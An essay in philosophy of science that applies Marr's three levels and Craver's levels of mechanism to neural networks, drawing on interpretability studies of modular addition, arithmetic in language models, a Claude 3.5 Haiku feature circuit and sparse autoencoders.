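Marr described the three levels as only loosely coupled. The task and the hardware influence the choice of procedure but usually leave several options open. Some facts therefore need an explanation at only one or two levels. For example, the spot people see after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the physical machinery of the eye. When a line drawing of a cube seems to flip back and forth, part of the explanation is presumably a network of neurons with two stable states, but Marr thought few people would be satisfied by an account that left out the drawing's two plausible three-dimensional interpretations.

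### How the environment answers the "why"

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) say in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that most commentators on Marr discuss what a system computes and neglect why it computes that. They illustrate the difference with the neural integrator, a network that helps move the eyes to the right position. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the network for horizontal movements seems to lie in two small regions of the brainstem. It receives signals that code how fast the eye is moving and produces signals that code where the eye should be.

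To get from velocity to position, the network has to integrate the velocity, or add it up over time. If an eye turns at 100 degrees per second for 0.05 seconds and then at 40 degrees per second for another 0.05 seconds, it turns by 5 + 2 = 7 degrees. A network that integrates the corresponding velocity signals will end up encoding a position 7 degrees further round.

The function is integration, and the reason for it lies outside the network. An eye's position is the integral of its velocity. The network's signals have to be related in the same way, or the eye will end up in the wrong place. Bechtel and Shagrir say this is why the network integrates rather than, for example, multiplying or factorizing. A scientist who studied only the brainstem could discover that the network integrates, but would have to look at the eye to see why this is useful.

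Scientists also used facts about the eye to find the function. Recordings showed that the network receives velocity signals and produces position signals. Theorists already knew that position is the integral of velocity, so they quickly inferred that the network integrates. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic about this method, because it is often unclear which facts about the environment matter.

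### Rival readings of the top level

Philosophers disagree about what the computational level is supposed to provide. Bechtel and Shagrir describe several views:

- **A statement of the task.** Some philosophers, including José Luis Bermúdez and William Ramsey, think the computational level only states what needs explaining, such as the fact that the network turns velocity signals into position signals. The explanation itself comes from the other two levels.
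- **An idealized competence.** Others, including Thomas Polger, think it describes what the system can do in ideal conditions, while the lower levels cover its actual performance.
- **A mathematical theory.** Frances Egan thinks it specifies the mathematical function, and that this is already explanatory.
- **An unfinished mechanism.** Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver group the computational and algorithmic levels together as sketches of a mechanism, which later research fills in.

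Marr's text counts against the first view, because he required the computational level to show that the function is appropriate for the task, which a bare statement of the task cannot do. The second view has better support. Marr compared his computational theories to the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, which specifies the structure of an English sentence but not how a listener works it out. Terry Winograd, an AI researcher, had criticized Chomsky's theory because it could not be made to run on a computer. Marr replied that stating the theory and finding a procedure are separate jobs, and that both are necessary.

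How we interpret the computational level affects what counts as a mistake. A pocket calculator may give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3. If the computational level describes an idealized competence, the calculator does ordinary arithmetic and the rounding belongs to a lower level. If it describes the function the calculator actually computes, the rounding is part of that function. Bechtel and Shagrir make a similar distinction between Marr and researchers who build Bayesian models of the mind, which describe how an ideal reasoner would update its beliefs. Marr wanted the function a system actually computes, even if the description is somewhat idealized, whereas the Bayesian modellers describe the function it should compute and assume that the real system comes close.

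### One system described in three ways

Craver argues that Marr's computational, algorithmic and hardware levels are three descriptions of the same whole system, and that the lower levels don't deal with smaller things. In his view, the hardware realizes the algorithm, which in the right setting realizes the computation. When a cashier totals a bill, for example, the cash register adds by carrying, and it carries by switching transistors. The carrying procedure is not a part of the addition in the way that a drawer is part of the register, nor is it an earlier stage of the addition. Craver also finds it awkward to say that the carrying causes the addition.

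A system's setting matters to what it computes as well as to why. Suppose a device subtracts 1 from 3 and gets 2. If its users read each number as a power of ten, the device has divided 1,000 by 10 and got 100. The procedure and the hardware are the same, but the computation is now division, so we cannot tell from a description of the device alone which of the two it computes.

Some critics doubt that the algorithmic level adds anything to a full description of the hardware. Bechtel and Shagrir answer with an example from cell biology, in which two components suppress each other. Models show that this arrangement can act as a switch that needs a strong signal to turn on and then stays on until the signal becomes much weaker. It works this way across a wide range of conditions and materials, as long as the two components suppress each other. A list of the molecules in one cell would not reveal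 this.

### A small transformer that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out all of this in unusual detail for one small neural network. They trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, to do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Their network used a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly too.

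At the computational level, the network takes two numbers, a and b, and gives the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 150 − 113 = 37.

At the algorithmic level, the network uses trigonometry:

1. It places each number on five dials, each with 113 marks. On one of them, every increase of 1 moves the position round by 14 marks. The number 100 therefore moves 1,400 marks round the dial and ends at mark 44, and 50 ends at mark 22. The network represents each position by the cosine and sine of its angle.
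2. It adds the two angles, which gives mark 44 + 22 = 66. Since it has cosines and sines and not the angles themselves, it uses two standard identities: cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. It compares the result with the position of every possible answer. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match. The number 37 is at mark 66, so it scores 1.
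4. It adds up the scores from the five dials and favours the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several dials because a single dial can give a wrong answer nearly the same score as the correct one. On the dial in the example, 45 is at mark 65, right next to the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998, but it is far from the correct position on some of the other dials. If all five dials count equally, 37 totals 5, 45 totals about 1.4, and 38 totals about −2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) summarizes the procedure as representing numbers by rotations and then combining the rotations.

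Nanda and colleagues found each of these steps in the network's weights. The weights that encode the input numbers rise and fall in regular waves at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network significantly uses five of them, one for each dial. Of the 512 units in the middle of the network, 433 respond much as if they were multiplying sines and cosines from a single dial. The output weights pick out ten patterns in these units, which correspond to the cosine and sine of the sum on each of the five dials.

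A close match between a formula and a network's activity could be a coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues also interfered with the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's predictions became much worse. When they removed everything except the five, the average penalty fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding noise. When they blocked the ten patterns, the penalty rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would have received for giving all 113 answers an equal probability.

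### The same function by different procedures

Marr's claim that one function can have several procedures is easy to test on networks like this one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add on a 59-hour clock. Some followed the procedure just described, which the researchers call the Clock. Others followed a different one, the Pizza, and both procedures gave perfect accuracy.

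The Pizza procedure also places the two numbers on a dial, but then finds the point halfway between them instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies toward 2, and the point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and the halfway point for any pair that adds up to 4 lies on the line through 2 and 8. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the point is on, or which pair of pizza slices it falls in.

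This works badly for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The networks compensated by using several dials on which different pairs were opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one dial, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely for pairs certain distances apart. A Clock network restricted in the same way was equally accurate whatever the distance between the numbers.

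Marr used the same kind of evidence in his work on vision. He pointed out that different procedures tend to fail in very different ways under difficult conditions. Experiments on human perception convinced him and Poggio that their first procedure for judging depth with two eyes was not the one the brain uses, so they replaced it but kept their theory of what the brain was computing.

The network's design strongly affected which procedure it learned. The Clock requires the network to multiply its inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that moves information between positions in the input. As Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened attention, the networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched. Only about a third of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles. The rest used lines or more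 complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out those networks' procedures in detail.

### How language models add

These networks learned only modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a similar procedure in three language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent.

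All three models represented a number as a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with four dials. The line gives the number's overall size, and the dials repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 27 + 38, adding 7 and 8 on the dial that repeats every 10 gives 5, so the answer ends in 5. The line and the dial that repeats every 100 place the answer near 65.

To test whether the models used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum, such as 12 + 38, and replaced its internal representation of 12 with their formula's prediction for 27. If the formula captured what the model used, the model should have moved towards the answer to 27 + 38. In GPT-J, the replacement raised that answer's score by up to 7.21 on average. Copying in the model's actual representation of 27 raised it by up to 8.34, while using a formula without dials raised it by only 3.09.

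They then traced the procedure through GPT-J's layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the two helices to the end of the sum. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They suspect that the model combines the helices with the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' network, but they could not find this central step. The helix for the total also explained less of what Llama did than of what the other two models did, although Llama was the best at addition.

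Nikankin and colleagues (2024) had already reached a different conclusion about the same three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that this group argued that the models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics that particular neurons carry out, rather than with a single definite algorithm.

The Clock and the Pizza do not conflict, because they describe different networks. The two accounts here, by contrast, describe how the same models do the same sums, and they answer the same one of Marr's questions. They can both be right only if each describes part of what the models do. That is possible, but it would take further experiments to show it. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods a model combines, and Zhong and colleagues found that small networks often run several imperfect copies of a procedure side by side.

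### Objective, function and problem

The question "What is this network doing?" can be about its training objective, the function it computes, or the problem that function solves. Only the last two apply to a cash register, because nobody trains it. People who discuss neural networks often treat all three as one question.

The training of Nanda and colleagues' network shows that the procedure a system uses (Marr's second level) can change while what it computes (the first) stays almost the same. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network memorized them. It soon got all of them right but most other sums wrong. Over the next several thousand passes, it gradually switched from memory to trigonometry on the training sums, while its scores stayed almost flat. By about 10,000 passes, it was getting nearly all the other sums right as well. The objective never changed,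 but training also pushed the weights towards zero throughout, and the trigonometric procedure needed smaller weights than the memorized answers did.

A function can also suit one problem and not another. Addition on a clock face is the right function for working out when a three-hour meeting will end. If the trained network were used to add up prices in a shop, it would still compute its function correctly, but it would give the wrong bill whenever the total passed 112 pence.

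| System | Training objective | Function it computes | Problem the function could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, early in training | Give the right answers to the training sums a high probability | Right answers to the training sums and wrong answers to most others | Looking up sums it has seen before |
| Small transformer, after training | The same | Addition on a clock of 113 hours | Telling the time on such a clock |
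| GPT-J, given a sum | Give the next token in a text a high probability | The right total for about four sums in five | Adding two numbers for a user |

GPT-J's errors raise the same issue as the calculator's rounding. On the competence reading, GPT-J computes addition and makes mistakes. If the computational level describes what a system actually computes, GPT-J computes a different function, which matches addition in all but about 1,950 of the 10,000 cases.

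### An explanation from the training objective

The objective can explain a good deal about the function without fully determining it. The best-known example is "Embers of Autoregression", a 2024 paper by Thomas McCoy and colleagues. ("Autoregression" means predicting each token from those before it.) McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text than when it is unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

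*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-4 that fit the prediction. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. The number 30 is presumably more common in ordinary text. GPT-4 decoded a message in a simple cipher 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent of the time when it was an unlikely string of words.

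Bayes' rule shows why a text predictor might behave like this. Suppose the list alone makes 29 three times as likely as 30, but 30 is ten times as common in text. A predictor that combines the two will favour 30 by 10 to 3, a probability of about 77 per cent. The rarer the correct answer is in text, the stronger the evidence from the list has to be for the predictor to favour it.

The same reasoning fits another result from McCoy and colleagues. Holtzman and Tan (2025) report in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that a model could decode a message in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by a fixed amount, but had trouble encoding one that way. Decoding produces ordinary English, while encoding produces a very unlikely string of letters.

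This is an explanation at the computational level, because it gives a reason for GPT-4 to favour common numbers without specifying the procedure, such as which layers do the counting or how a number's frequency affects the result. The explanation also depends on which problem we take the model to be solving. Favouring common numbers when the evidence is weak is sensible for predicting ordinary text but an error for counting letters. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 count.

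### Do the levels suit language models?

Ku and colleagues argue that Marr's levels suit language models well because developers write a model's training objective, whereas scientists who study the brain have to guess what evolution shaped it to do. Researchers can therefore start at the computational level with the training objective, which they understand, and use it to predict behaviour they don't understand.

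Researchers can also compare a model's answers with an ideal solution. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. When researchers asked GPT-4 to estimate the probabilities of related events, its answers broke rules of this kind systematically, in a pattern similar to people's. In another experiment, models chose between gambles almost completely rationally when they wrote out their reasoning first, but without it their choices were noisier and they sometimes ignored the probabilities. Researchers can use differences like these to decide where to look for an explanation at the algorithmic level.

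Angelou is more cautious in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (2025). She gives examples of good explanations at each level but calls the scheme a "leaky abstraction" when people apply it to language models. Programmers use this term for a simplification that fails to hide all the details beneath it. She thinks researchers usually have to choose where one level ends and the next begins, and argue for that choice.

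The addition examples support her view at both ends of the scheme. Ku and colleagues base the computational level on the training objective, but the small transformer had the same objective when it memorized sums as when it added them. Researchers therefore have to combine an account of the objective with tests of what the network computes, and decide which problem matters. This difficulty matters less for "Embers of Autoregression", which used the objective to make a prediction and then tested it.

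The boundary between the algorithmic and implementation levels is also unclear. Ku and colleagues place artificial neurons and their circuits at the implementation level, by analogy with cells in the brain. But a network's weights are numbers that can run on different kinds of chip, just as a register and a child can both use the carrying procedure, so the weights look more like part of the procedure. An earlier version of Marr's scheme, in Marr and Poggio's 1976 paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had four levels. It separated the particular mechanisms that carry out an algorithm from the hardware that realizes them, so weights would count as mechanisms and chips as hardware. With only three levels, one researcher can reasonably call Nanda and colleagues' work on the weights a study of the algorithm while another calls it a study of the implementation,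 even if they agree about everything in the network.

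## Levels of mechanism: wholes and their working parts

Marr's levels are three ways of describing one whole system, whereas levels of mechanism relate what a whole does to what its working parts do. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head. Touch neurons fire, other neurons relay the signal to motor neurons, and the motor neurons make muscles contract. The firing of a touch neuron is one level below the worm's retreat, and the flow of charged particles across that neuron's membrane is one level below the firing.

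According to Craver, one activity is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component of the other, meaning that it is part of that activity in space and time and is relevant to it. Craver ranks activities and properties because those are what people explain. For example, people explain how an elephant circulates its blood, not the elephant itself.

### Relevant parts

Most things have many parts that are not components. Craver points out that one could divide his dog, Spike, into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections of equal length. Unlike his heart and leg muscles, these parts don't help to explain anything Spike does.

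The activity determines which parts are relevant. A pool player's hair is part of the player, and the player is part of the team, but the hair has nothing to do with the team's victory. The muscles that move the player's cue arm contribute to the shot, which contributes to the victory. Craver therefore thinks people have to name the activity at the top of a hierarchy before they can say what belongs at lower levels.

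### Organized parts

The mass of a sand pile is, for practical purposes, the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged. Craver calls a property like this an aggregate. But in a mechanism, the arrangement of the parts matters. The hippocampus, for example, is a brain region that helps animals learn their way around. If someone rearranged its cells into a bust of the Dalai Lama, their total mass would stay the same, but they could no longer help an animal learn a maze.

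A mechanism can therefore do things that none of its parts can do alone, but this is not mysterious. For example, two toothpicks can work as a catapult if one lies across the other. Most mechanisms also contain some aggregates. The electric current through a channel in a neuron's membrane, for instance, is the total charge that the particles carry through it.

### Levels within one mechanism

Levels of mechanism are local, because activities can be compared by level only within one hierarchy of wholes and parts. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, give the example of stars and starfish. Both have parts within parts, but of different kinds, and the levels in one do not correspond to those in the other. It likewise makes no sense to ask whether hippocampi are at a higher or lower level than horses.

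Levels of mechanism are defined only within a particular mechanism, which is easy to forget when we say that "cells are at a lower level than organs." The cells in a particular kidney are at a lower level than that kidney's work, but not than the work of a hippocampus, because they contribute nothing to it. Similarly, a puffin's heart is not at a lower level than an elephant.

Even within one mechanism, components don't form neat layers. Suppose two components are on the same level when neither is part of the other. In the worm, the touch neuron's firing and the muscle's contraction are then on the same level. The flow of particles into the neuron is also on the same level as the muscle's contraction. But that flow is part of the neuron's firing, so it is a level below the firing. The philosopher Lindley Darden raised this problem with Craver, who replied that it matters only to someone who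 expects every component to have one definite level.

### Why parts do not cause the whole

Whether the touch neuron causes the worm to back away depends on what "back away" means. If it means the final movement, the neuron fires earlier and is one of its causes. If it means the whole response, from the touch to the movement, the firing is part of that response. To cause the whole response, the firing would have to cause itself, but a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The philosopher David Lewis similarly pointed out that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause someone to speak the first half of it.

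All the parts together do not cause the whole either. Craver repeats a story about an early Betty Crocker cookbook, which apparently explained that microwaves make the molecules in soup rub together, and that the friction heats the soup. This explanation treats heat as a further effect of the molecules' motion. But the soup's temperature consists in the average energy of that motion, so once the molecules are moving faster, the soup is already hotter.

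"The soup is hot" and "its molecules are moving fast" describe the same thing, so the motion realizes the heat, much as hardware realizes an algorithm. A single neuron's firing, by contrast, is only one part of the worm's response. Povich and Craver reserve the term "mechanistic level" for this relation between a whole and one of its components.

### A test for components

If components do not cause the whole, scientists need some other way to identify them. In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. A part's activity is a component of the whole's activity if changing the part changes the whole, and changing the whole changes the part. Philosophers call the relation that the test looks for constitutive relevance. Neuroscientists use three kinds of experiment to establish it:

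- **Inhibition.** They destroy the touch neuron, touch the worm's head and see whether the worm still backs away.
- **Stimulation.** They make the neuron fire with an electric current and see whether the worm backs away without a touch.
- **Activation.** They touch the worm's head and record whether the neuron fires.

The test must be run in both directions because each rules out a different mistake. A worm that is too cold to move will not back away, but touching its head does not change its temperature, so warmth is only a background condition. A touch may also set off neurons that play no role in the retreat. A recording would show them firing, but destroying them would not change how the worm moves.

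### The fat-handedness objection

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the test is inconsistent. Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. To find out whether one thing affects another, an experimenter has to change the first in a way that can affect the second only through the first. For example, an experimenter testing whether barometers cause storms should move the needle by hand. Waiting for air pressure to fall wouldn't work, because air pressure affects the weather directly as well as moving the needle.

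Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium flows out of certain cells, the pressure in them drops, and the tissue collapses. To test whether changing the whole changes the part, an experimenter might touch a leaf to make it fold and then look at the cells. But a leaf can't fold differently unless some of its parts behave differently. The touch therefore changes the folding and the cells together, as air pressure changes both a barometer's needle and the weather. Philosophers call this a "fat-handed" intervention.

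Woodward's rules exclude fat-handed interventions. Every way of changing the folding is fat-handed, so the test implies that the folding has no components. The same argument applies to any other whole. The philosopher Bert Leuridan concludes instead that parts and wholes cause each other, but most philosophers who write about mechanisms reject this.

Baumgartner and Gebharter point out that the test would prove too little if the rules were relaxed to allow fat-handed interventions. A touch that affected the leaf and the cells separately would make them change together even if the cells were not part of the folding.

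### Two replies

Baumgartner and Gebharter's own solution is to try many interventions. If the folding and the changes in the cells were just two effects of a touch, someone should eventually find a way to produce one without the other, just as a person can move a barometer's needle without changing the weather. If every intervention that makes the leaf fold also changes the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity is part of the folding. This conclusion is never certain, because the next experiment might separate the two. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, call this approach the "No De-Coupling" account.

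Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that the experiments never involved an intervention on a whole. An experimenter touches the worm's head, which starts the process, and records from a neuron partway through. If she destroys the neuron first, she learns whether the touch can still produce the movement. If she stimulates the neuron, she learns whether its activity is enough to produce the movement. These are ordinary tests of whether earlier stages cause later ones. Together they show that the neuron's firing lies causally between the touch and the movement, and Craver and colleagues now think that this is what makes something a component.

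They add a matching requirement, which is that the activity an experimenter produces or blocks must be similar, in kind and amount, to what happens in the normal process. If a touch makes a neuron fire in bursts, but the experimenter makes it fire steadily 80 times a second, she has tested two different activities. Extreme stimulation can kill a touch neuron, but brushing the worm's head with a hair cannot, so an experiment with extreme stimulation reveals nothing about the normal response.

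A part that passes the revised test is a component, but some components fail it. Removing one kidney may not noticeably affect the body's fluid balance, because the other kidney takes over. The bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the axle between the pedals, is essential for riding, but stimulating it does not make the bicycle move. Povich and Craver mention a definition by Mark Couch that handles the kidneys better. Couch counts something as a component if it is a necessary member of some set of parts that is enough for the activity, even if another set would also be enough. The left kidney qualifies because a body with only that kidney could not balance its fluids without it.

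The reply from Craver and colleagues removes the inconsistency by treating the whole as a process with a start and an end. But someone has to decide where it starts and ends. The touch neuron is a component if a biologist wants to explain how a touch leads to movement, but only an earlier cause if she wants to explain how a signal in the motor neurons leads to movement.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

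Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used all three kinds of experiment on a language model in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person might work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the model might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

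The network's individual units were hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce parts of the model's internal calculations using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often responds to something people can recognize, such as text about Texas. They then traced how the active features influenced one another and the answer. After grouping related features by hand, they found the following steps:

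1. "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas. The word "state" contributes to this.
2. Meanwhile, "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The features for Texas and for naming a capital together activate features for saying "Austin". They also raise the score of "Austin" directly.

They also found a direct path from the Dallas features to the features for saying "Austin", so the model used both this shortcut and the two-step route through Texas at the same time.

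This trace came from the second network, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model tended to name the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

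They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", those for China "Beijing", and those for the Byzantine Empire "Constantinople". These results are strong evidence that the Texas features are a component. If the model had used only the direct association, replacing those features would not have led it to name the new place's capital.

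Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which the features never have in normal operation. Some replacements also needed unusually strong features, especially for places that were not US states. Replacing one state with another is closer to what the model normally does, so under the matching requirement it is better evidence about how the model normally answers.

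In Craver's terms, the activity at the top is continuing this prompt with "Austin", and the activity of the Texas features is one level below. The Dallas features are active before the Texas features but are not part of them, so they are not at a lower level of mechanism. Researchers often call the early layers of a network "low-level", but they mean the order of processing. Povich and Craver make the same distinction for the brain's visual areas, where "lower" areas pass signals to "higher" ones without being parts of them.

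The hierarchy is also specific to this answer. The Texas features may help the model write about Houston, but they presumably aren't involved when it multiplies two numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts covered a small fraction of what the model was doing. The second network did not reproduce the original perfectly, so each trace included unexplained errors. They also took the model's attention as given, so the trace shows what information attention moved but not why the model attended to the words it did.

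### Looking for a network's basic parts

The components in the Dallas circuit are features, which Lindsey and colleagues obtained by training another network. Features may not really be parts of the language model. Its units are more obvious candidates, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a single feature usually involves many units.

A feature can be a component even if it is spread across several units. Craver notes that a synapse, the connection between two neurons, includes part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them. Biologists treat it as one thing because its parts work together to pass on a signal. A feature could be a component for the same reason, if the activity it consists of performs a function in the network.

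Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that takes the activity at one point in a language model and represents it as a combination of features from a long list. Training penalizes it for two things:

training penalty = error in reproducing the activity + λ × penalty for using many features

The number λ sets how strongly the training favours using few features. The researcher also chooses the length of the list.

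Some researchers hoped that a long enough list would contain the network's true basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this. It defines a "canonical" set of units as one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a feature lowered the smaller autoencoder's error, it had supplied missing information. If it raised the error, the smaller autoencoder already covered that information, which was now counted twice.

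Some features in the larger lists were variations on features in the smaller lists, while others were new. Of the 1,536 features in one list, 657 had no close match in the list of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". The average error fell from 2.72 for the shortest list but was still 1.14 for the longest, so even the longest was incomplete.

Longer lists also contained less basic features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features could have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square would require two features. A list of nine could have one for each combination, so a blue square would require only one. Training penalizes an autoencoder for using many features at once, so it favours the nine combinations when the list is long enough, although the six are more basic.

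Leask and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by training another autoencoder on the features. It broke 49,152 features down into combinations of about four smaller ones each, drawn from a list of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination of features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given a description of the smaller features and five options for the original, it picked the right one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

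These combinations captured only about 55 per cent of the variation among the original features, so the Einstein feature may contain more than its listed parts. Leask and colleagues tested only two fairly small language models and did not include the very largest autoencoders. The researchers are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the length of the list to suit the task. Their results count strongly against the idea that larger autoencoders will eventually reveal a single correct list, but do not rule out that another method could find one.

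### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers who agree on the units may still disagree about which ones form the circuit. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that had learned simple logical rules. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation, which nobody could do for a large language model.

One such rule is "exclusive or", which gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". There are at least two ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is "yes" and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check whether the first input is "yes" but not the second, or the second but not the first.

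To see how one network could support both explanations, imagine that it has four internal units, each with a value of 1 when active and 0 otherwise:

| Unit | When it is active | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least one input is "yes" | Adds 1 |
| B | Both inputs are "yes" | Subtracts 1 |
| C | Only the first input is "yes" | Adds 1 |
| D | Only the second input is "yes" | Adds 1 |

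The network answers "yes" if the total is above one half. If exactly one input is "yes", the total is 2, and otherwise it is 0, so the network is always right. But if we remove C and D, the totals become 1 and 0, and the network is still always right. The same is true if we remove A and B. One researcher could therefore conclude that the circuit is A and B, and another that it is C and D. The pairs are like the two kidneys, because the network needs only one pair to work.

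Méloux and colleagues tested two common strategies for explaining a network. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. The second is to start with a possible algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it. Neither strategy led to a single answer. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place.

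A circuit can have several interpretations because researchers must decide what its activity stands for. Suppose a unit is active when at least one of the two units before it is active. If activity means "yes", the unit computes "or". If inactivity means "yes" for all three units, the same unit computes "and", because it is inactive only when both units before it are inactive.

These results come from tiny networks, so they do not show how many explanations would fit the Dallas circuit. A large language model has many more units that could form alternative circuits, but it also handles many more prompts, which could rule out explanations that fit only one prompt. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. If researchers only want to predict and control what a network does, several explanations may serve them equally well.

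### How much of the hierarchy is a choice

Craver has always accepted that people choose which activity to explain, and that this affects which parts they find. When the anatomist Camillo Golgi studied nerve cells, he described their shapes and internal structures. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who wanted to know how nerve signals travel, described membranes and voltages. On this view, scientists still discover the hierarchy, because once they have chosen an activity, the facts determine which parts contribute to it.

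Leask and colleagues' results suggest that researchers studying neural networks also have to choose how finely to divide the activity. Their example of coloured shapes shows why experiments may not settle this choice. Suppose the feature for "blue square" is exactly the sum of the features for "blue" and "square", and the feature for "red square" is likewise the sum of "red" and "square". Replacing "blue square" with "red square" then changes the network's activity in the same way as replacing "blue" with "red". Because the two interventions are identical, no experiment on the network could favour a list of combined features over a list of separate colours and shapes.

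There may be fewer such choices in living things. Povich and Craver recall the economist Herbert Simon's story of two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Tempus has to hold every piece in place until the watch is complete, so she loses all her work whenever someone interrupts her. Hora first builds small assemblies that stay together, so she loses only the one she is working on. Simon concluded that evolved systems tend to consist of fairly independent parts, which gives scientists natural places to divide them.

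This argument applies less clearly to neural networks. Training usually adjusts all the weights together, and no group of them has to be stable on its own before the rest are in place. Povich and Craver say that some mechanisms, such as regular networks of simple nodes, have no natural level between the whole and its smallest parts. A trained network may still develop clear parts, as the small adding network did with its five dials, but researchers cannot assume that it will.

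Some choices produce better explanations than others. Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompt, trained the features and grouped them by hand, but they did not choose the result of replacing Texas with California. If the model had still answered "Austin", that would have been evidence against their account of the two-step route. Another researcher could use a longer list of features and divide Texas into several components, or add a level that Lindsey and colleagues left out, but she could not reasonably say that the activity they labelled "Texas" contributes nothing to the answer.

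## Why stances, Marr's levels and levels of mechanism do not match one to one

Dennett's three stances do not match Marr's three levels one to one, though people often pair the physical stance with the implementation level, the design stance with the algorithmic level, and the intentional stance with the computational level. Some also bring in levels of mechanism by treating these pairs as a single ladder that runs from a whole system down to its smallest parts. If they were right, "at different levels" would mean much the same thing in all three schemes.

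### Where the pairing comes from

The best support comes from *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), a presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Newell started from the levels that computer engineers already used. At the bottom are devices such as transistors, followed by electrical circuits, logic circuits that process bits, and programs that process symbols. An engineer can describe a computer at one of these levels without mentioning the others, and can also define each level in terms of the one below.

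Newell proposed another level above programs, the knowledge level, at which the system is an agent with a body, some goals and some knowledge. The main law at this level is that if an agent knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell's example is a man waiting at a restaurant for a friend who knows where it is and promised to come. The man expects her to arrive, and is puzzled when she doesn't, without having any view about what happens in her brain.

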